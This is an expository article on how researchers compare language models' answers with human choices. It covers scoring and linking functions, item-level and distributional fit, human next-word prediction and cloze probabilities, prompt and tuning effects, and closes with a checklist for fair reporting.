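No method was best for every model. Label scoring worked best for text-davinci-002, Llama 2 7B and Flan-T5-XL. For GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, free generation was slightly better, and even full-answer scoring beat label scoring. The best method also varied with the kind of meaning. For text-davinci-002, free generation, full-answer scoring and label scoring were each best on some of the seven kinds. The choice of method seemed to matter most for the weaker models. Ratings took more computation with no clear benefit, and embedding similarity generally did poorly.

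Tsvilodub and colleagues also measured how well each combination of model and method fitted the human choices, by calculating how likely those choices would be if people picked the right option as often as the model did. Suppose people are right in 80 of 100 answers. The log-likelihood of those answers is −50.0 under a model that is right 80% of the time, −55.5 under one that is right 65% of the time, and −64.0 under one that is right 95% of the time, so the most accurate of the three fits the human answers worst.

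In the data, accuracy and fit mostly rose together, because no combination beat people on all seven kinds of meaning. We shouldn't expect the two to rise together for models that outscore people. The measure also leaves out which wrong option people chose, so it can't show whether models and people make the same mistakes.

### Matching the total but not the items

*Bayesian Statistical Modeling with Predictors from LLMs* (Franke, Tsvilodub and Carcassi, 2024), a follow-up study, tested whether models could predict people's choices on single items. In the study, 302 people played a communication game with 100 items. A player might read about a blue square, a blue circle and a green square, then decide which one a speaker means by "blue". The blue square is the best guess, because a speaker who meant the circle could have said "circle". In the other half of the game, players chose a word to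 describe an object.

Their linking function has an adjustable setting, α:

P(option) ∝ exp(α × score)

Here the score is the option's log-probability per token. With a very large α, the top option is always chosen, and an α near zero makes all the options almost equally likely. Squaring the probabilities in the invented example is the same as setting α to 2. Franke and colleagues also allowed for a small chance of a random choice, and fitted both α and that chance to the human data.

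Even with this freedom, GPT-3.5 failed a standard statistical check of whether the fitted model could have produced the human choices item by item. It strongly favoured the right option on some items and another option on others, and people's choices didn't follow this pattern. The data are noisy, with only about six human choices per item for each half of the game, but the check allows for that. A simple cognitive model that predicts the same rates for every item passed it.

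GPT-3.5 matched people much better on the totals. The researchers counted its top option on each item and adjusted the counts with another fitted setting. The adjusted counts matched the overall human choices in both halves of the game. Averages of the scores or the probabilities did not match them in the half where players chose an object.

Franke and colleagues call the successful version "right for the wrong reasons", because always taking the top option clearly gives wrong predictions of people's answers to single items. Suppose that on each item, 70% of people choose the right option, while a model ranks it first on 70 items out of 100. Both are 70% accurate, but the model predicts that everyone will get the same 30 items wrong.

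The researchers repeated the analysis with six Llama 2 models, and none matched the human data item by item. Counts of the models' top options fitted the totals for five of the six models when players chose a word, but for only one when they chose an object.

### Comparing whole distributions

More recent studies compare the full spread of answers. The largest, *CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), converted 258 psychology experiments from 100 papers into a common format and ran them on 50 models released between April 2024 and April 2026. It first compared average answers. On the text experiments, the squared correlation between model and human averages was 0.59 for the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with about 0.93 expected between two groups of people. A model could score a perfect 1 on this measure even if all its ratings were 20 points too high.

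When Wu and colleagues asked a model the same question repeatedly, its answers varied less than different people's answers. GPT-5.2 showed 72% of the human variation, Gemini 3.1 Pro 38%, Gemma 4 14% and Claude Opus 10%. So they also asked each model to estimate what share of people would give each answer. On text experiments, this cut Gemini 3.1 Pro's median distance to the human distribution from 0.29 to 0.11, where 0 is a perfect match.

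Sampling a model repeatedly shows how varied its own answers are, while asking it to state a distribution shows how well it can predict the answers of a group of people. A model could be good at predicting people's answers without answering as they do.

*Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) compares stated distributions with two sampling methods, one that repeats the same question five times and another that rewords the question each time. With five samples, the smallest nonzero share an answer can have is 20%.

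How closely a model matches people also depends on the questions. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) found large gaps between models and people on questions that divided people, and much smaller ones where people mostly agreed. *Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human Misalignment in Multiple Choice Settings* (2025) found the same pattern in GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers to survey questions. A model that always gives the most popular answer will score as very similar to people on a test where nearly everyone agrees.

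The choice of distance measure also affects the score. Suppose 70%, 29% and 1% of people choose three options, and a model predicts 60%, 20% and 20%. Jensen-Shannon divergence, a common measure, compares each distribution with the average of the two. Subtracting it from 1 gives an agreement score of 0.92. A chi-square measure divides each squared difference by the human share, so the error on the rarest option counts heavily. Converting this measure to a score between 0 and 1 gives 0.21. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) reports a similar contrast in real survey data. Most models seemed to agree well with human security experts on the first measure and poorly on the second.

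### People against models at predicting the next word

Next-word prediction seems to offer a more direct comparison, because it is what language models are trained to do. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (2022), Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues had 60 people repeatedly guess the next token in web text and showed them the right answer after each guess. People were right on 29% of their 18,530 guesses, while GPT-3 was right 56% of the time on the same dataset. Even GPT-Neo-125M, a model about the size of the smallest GPT-2, beat every participant. Practice didn't seem to help much, since the seven people who made over 500 guesses were right only 26% to 32% of the time.

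Part of the gap arises because the participants had not studied how the tokeniser splits words, and the gap was considerably smaller for tokens that were whole words. The result doesn't mean that GPT-Neo-125M writes better than people. A person needs only one good continuation to write a coherent sentence, whereas predicting well requires estimating the probability of all the likely ones.

To compare perplexity as well as accuracy, the researchers needed the probability that people gave to the token that actually came next. This is hard to measure because nobody can write down probabilities for about 50,000 tokens, and asking directly about the right token would give it away. Shlegeris and colleagues instead showed 54 people two tokens, one from the real text and one from GPT-2, and asked how likely each was to be the real one. If h(x) is the probability a person gives to token x, the probability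 of the right token y follows from the ratios:

h(y) = 1 ÷ Σ [h(x) ÷ h(y)]

The sum covers every token x in the vocabulary, including y. If there were only three tokens, and a person thought each of the other two half as likely as y, the sum would be 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2, and h(y) would be 0.5. The researchers estimated the full sum from a few tokens to which GPT-2 assigned high probability.

People had a higher estimated perplexity than GPT-2, but the estimate is rough. It assumes that everyone has the same expectations. Players could also choose only 11 probabilities, from 1% to 99%, so someone who thought one token was a million times likelier than the other could answer only 99 to 1. Some players found the scoring system confusing. The researchers acknowledge that the figure is probably high partly because people find it hard to put numbers on their expectations.

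A cloze test avoids this difficulty because each person gives only one word, but the resulting probabilities describe the group. If half the participants are certain of one word and half are certain of another, each word gets a probability of 50%, although no participant thought the two equally likely.

Words that nobody gives are another problem, because a probability of zero has infinite surprisal. Nair and Oh added 1 to the count for each word and a constant V to the total number of responses. With 40 responses, a word that nobody gave has a surprisal of log₂(40 + V), which is 7.9 bits if V is 200 and 11.0 bits if V is 2,000. In their data this choice hardly affected the fit to reading times, but it would matter in a direct comparison with a model's surprisal.

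Buxó-Lugo and colleagues used cloze responses to 3,085 unfinished sentences, such as "He hated bees and feared encountering a". The version of Pythia with 160 million parameters matched the responses best, with a rank correlation of 0.452. Agreement was weaker for less common responses, possibly because so few people gave them.

In *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction*, Jacobs and Grobol (2026) used the same sentences, each with at least 100 responses, and found that larger Pythia models generally matched people better. The largest they tried, with 2.8 billion parameters, reached 0.485. Reading-time studies usually find the opposite, so the same model can look more or less human depending on which response researchers measure.

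Even that model gave people's common answers too little probability. It assigned an average probability of about 0.25 to words that 75% of people gave. Jacobs and Grobol measured only the first token of each answer, but this can't explain the shortfall, because a word can't be more probable than its first token. The shortfall remained when the probabilities were rescaled over the answers that people gave.

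In *Predict the Next Word*, Ilia (2024) also found that GPT-2, BLOOM and ChatGPT reproduced the variety of human answers poorly. A linking function can make a model's probabilities flatter or more extreme, but *Large-scale cloze evaluation* (2024) points out that this normally leaves the ranking of the answers unchanged. For example, if a model ranks people's favourite answer tenth, that answer will normally stay tenth after the adjustment.

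### Different conditions for models and people

People who take a multiple-choice test see all the options, but in full-answer scoring the model receives only one at a time, as Tsvilodub and colleagues note. Label scoring removes this difference, though smaller ones can remain. For example, people in the pragmatics test were told to answer as quickly as possible, but the researchers left this instruction out of the models' prompts.

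The wording of the prompt can also change the probabilities a model assigns to the same text. In *Production and Perception in LLMs*, Marklová, Milička and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B write poems about animals, then measured the probabilities of the same tokens after other prompts. Rewording the request for a poem changed each token's probability by 0.010 on average, while presenting the poem as someone else's work to rate changed it by 0.034. The gap was smaller with more prompts, but it appeared in all five models they tested. Comparisons between a model's probabilities and readers' judgements may therefore depend on whether the model is prompted to write the text or to judge it.

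Instruction tuning makes the comparison even harder. A model's probabilities are well calibrated if, for example, answers it gives a 70% probability are right 70% of the time. Tsvilodub and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may have damaged calibration in GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, which could explain why it did best when it wrote its own answers.

The communication game provides some indirect evidence that tuning exaggerates differences between options. When players chose a word, the best-fitting α was between 1.3 and 1.9 for the three Llama 2 base models, but between 0.35 and 0.44 for the chat versions. The researchers had to flatten the chat models' scores much more to match people. For the largest model, a difference of 2 nats per token between two options translates into odds of about 41 to 1 in the base version and 2 to 1 in the chat version. None of these models fitted the single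 items well, so the figures are only a rough guide to the size of the effect.

Models that reason before they answer have no single answer probability to read off. *PiCSAR* (2025), a method for choosing among a model's attempts at a problem, splits the log-probability of an attempt into two parts, one for the reasoning and one for the answer given that reasoning. The overall probability of an answer is a sum over all the reasoning the model might have written:

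P(answer | question) = Σ P(reasoning | question) × P(answer | reasoning, question)

Suppose 60% of a model's attempts lead to answer A and 40% to answer B, and by the end of each attempt the model gives its conclusion a probability of 0.99. Any single attempt will then show a probability of 0.99 for either A or B, but the probability of A averaged over all attempts is about 0.60. Researchers have to estimate this average by sampling because they can't add up every possible line of reasoning.

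*The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) shows the effect in models that work with images and text. On 200 visual mathematics questions, the researchers asked a model to reason and answer several times in one conversation. After the first round, the probability of its answer rose to almost 1. On another test, the more often an answer appeared in the reasoning, the more confident the model tended to be in that answer, even when the answer was wrong.

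On mathematics questions, *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) found that probabilities from the whole reasoning text were better calibrated than those of the answer alone, for every model and dataset it tested. Better calibration helps predict whether an answer is right, but not necessarily how many people would choose it. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses three measures of a model's confidence, based on its hidden states, its token probabilities and how consistent its reasoning is across repeated runs.

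### What a fair comparison should report

A reader needs the following details to judge whether a model really answers like people:

- **The model.** Give the exact version and say whether it is a base or tuned model. Publish the raw scores too. OpenAI has since shut off access to two of the models in the pragmatics comparison, so nobody can run them again.
- **The task on each side.** Give the full instructions, the options and their order, and note anything that only people or only the model received.
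- **The linking function.** Say which settings came from the human data, and show the results under at least one other reasonable rule. Tsvilodub and colleagues suggest registering the analysis in advance, so that researchers can't pick the most flattering method afterwards.
- **The probabilities before rescaling.** Report how much total probability the options received or, for sampled answers, the number of samples and the sampling settings.
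- **Single items and wrong answers.** Show where the model and people disagree, as well as their overall accuracy.
- **Exposure to the study.** Check whether the model may have seen the materials in training. Gemini 3.1 Pro could name the source paper for 29 of 175 experiments in *CogGym*, although this had no clear relation to how well it matched people.
- **Agreement among people.** Use the same measure to compare one group of people with another. Wu and colleagues reran 15 of their experiments with 521 new participants, whose average answers had a squared correlation of 0.84 with the original ones. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figure was 0.62.
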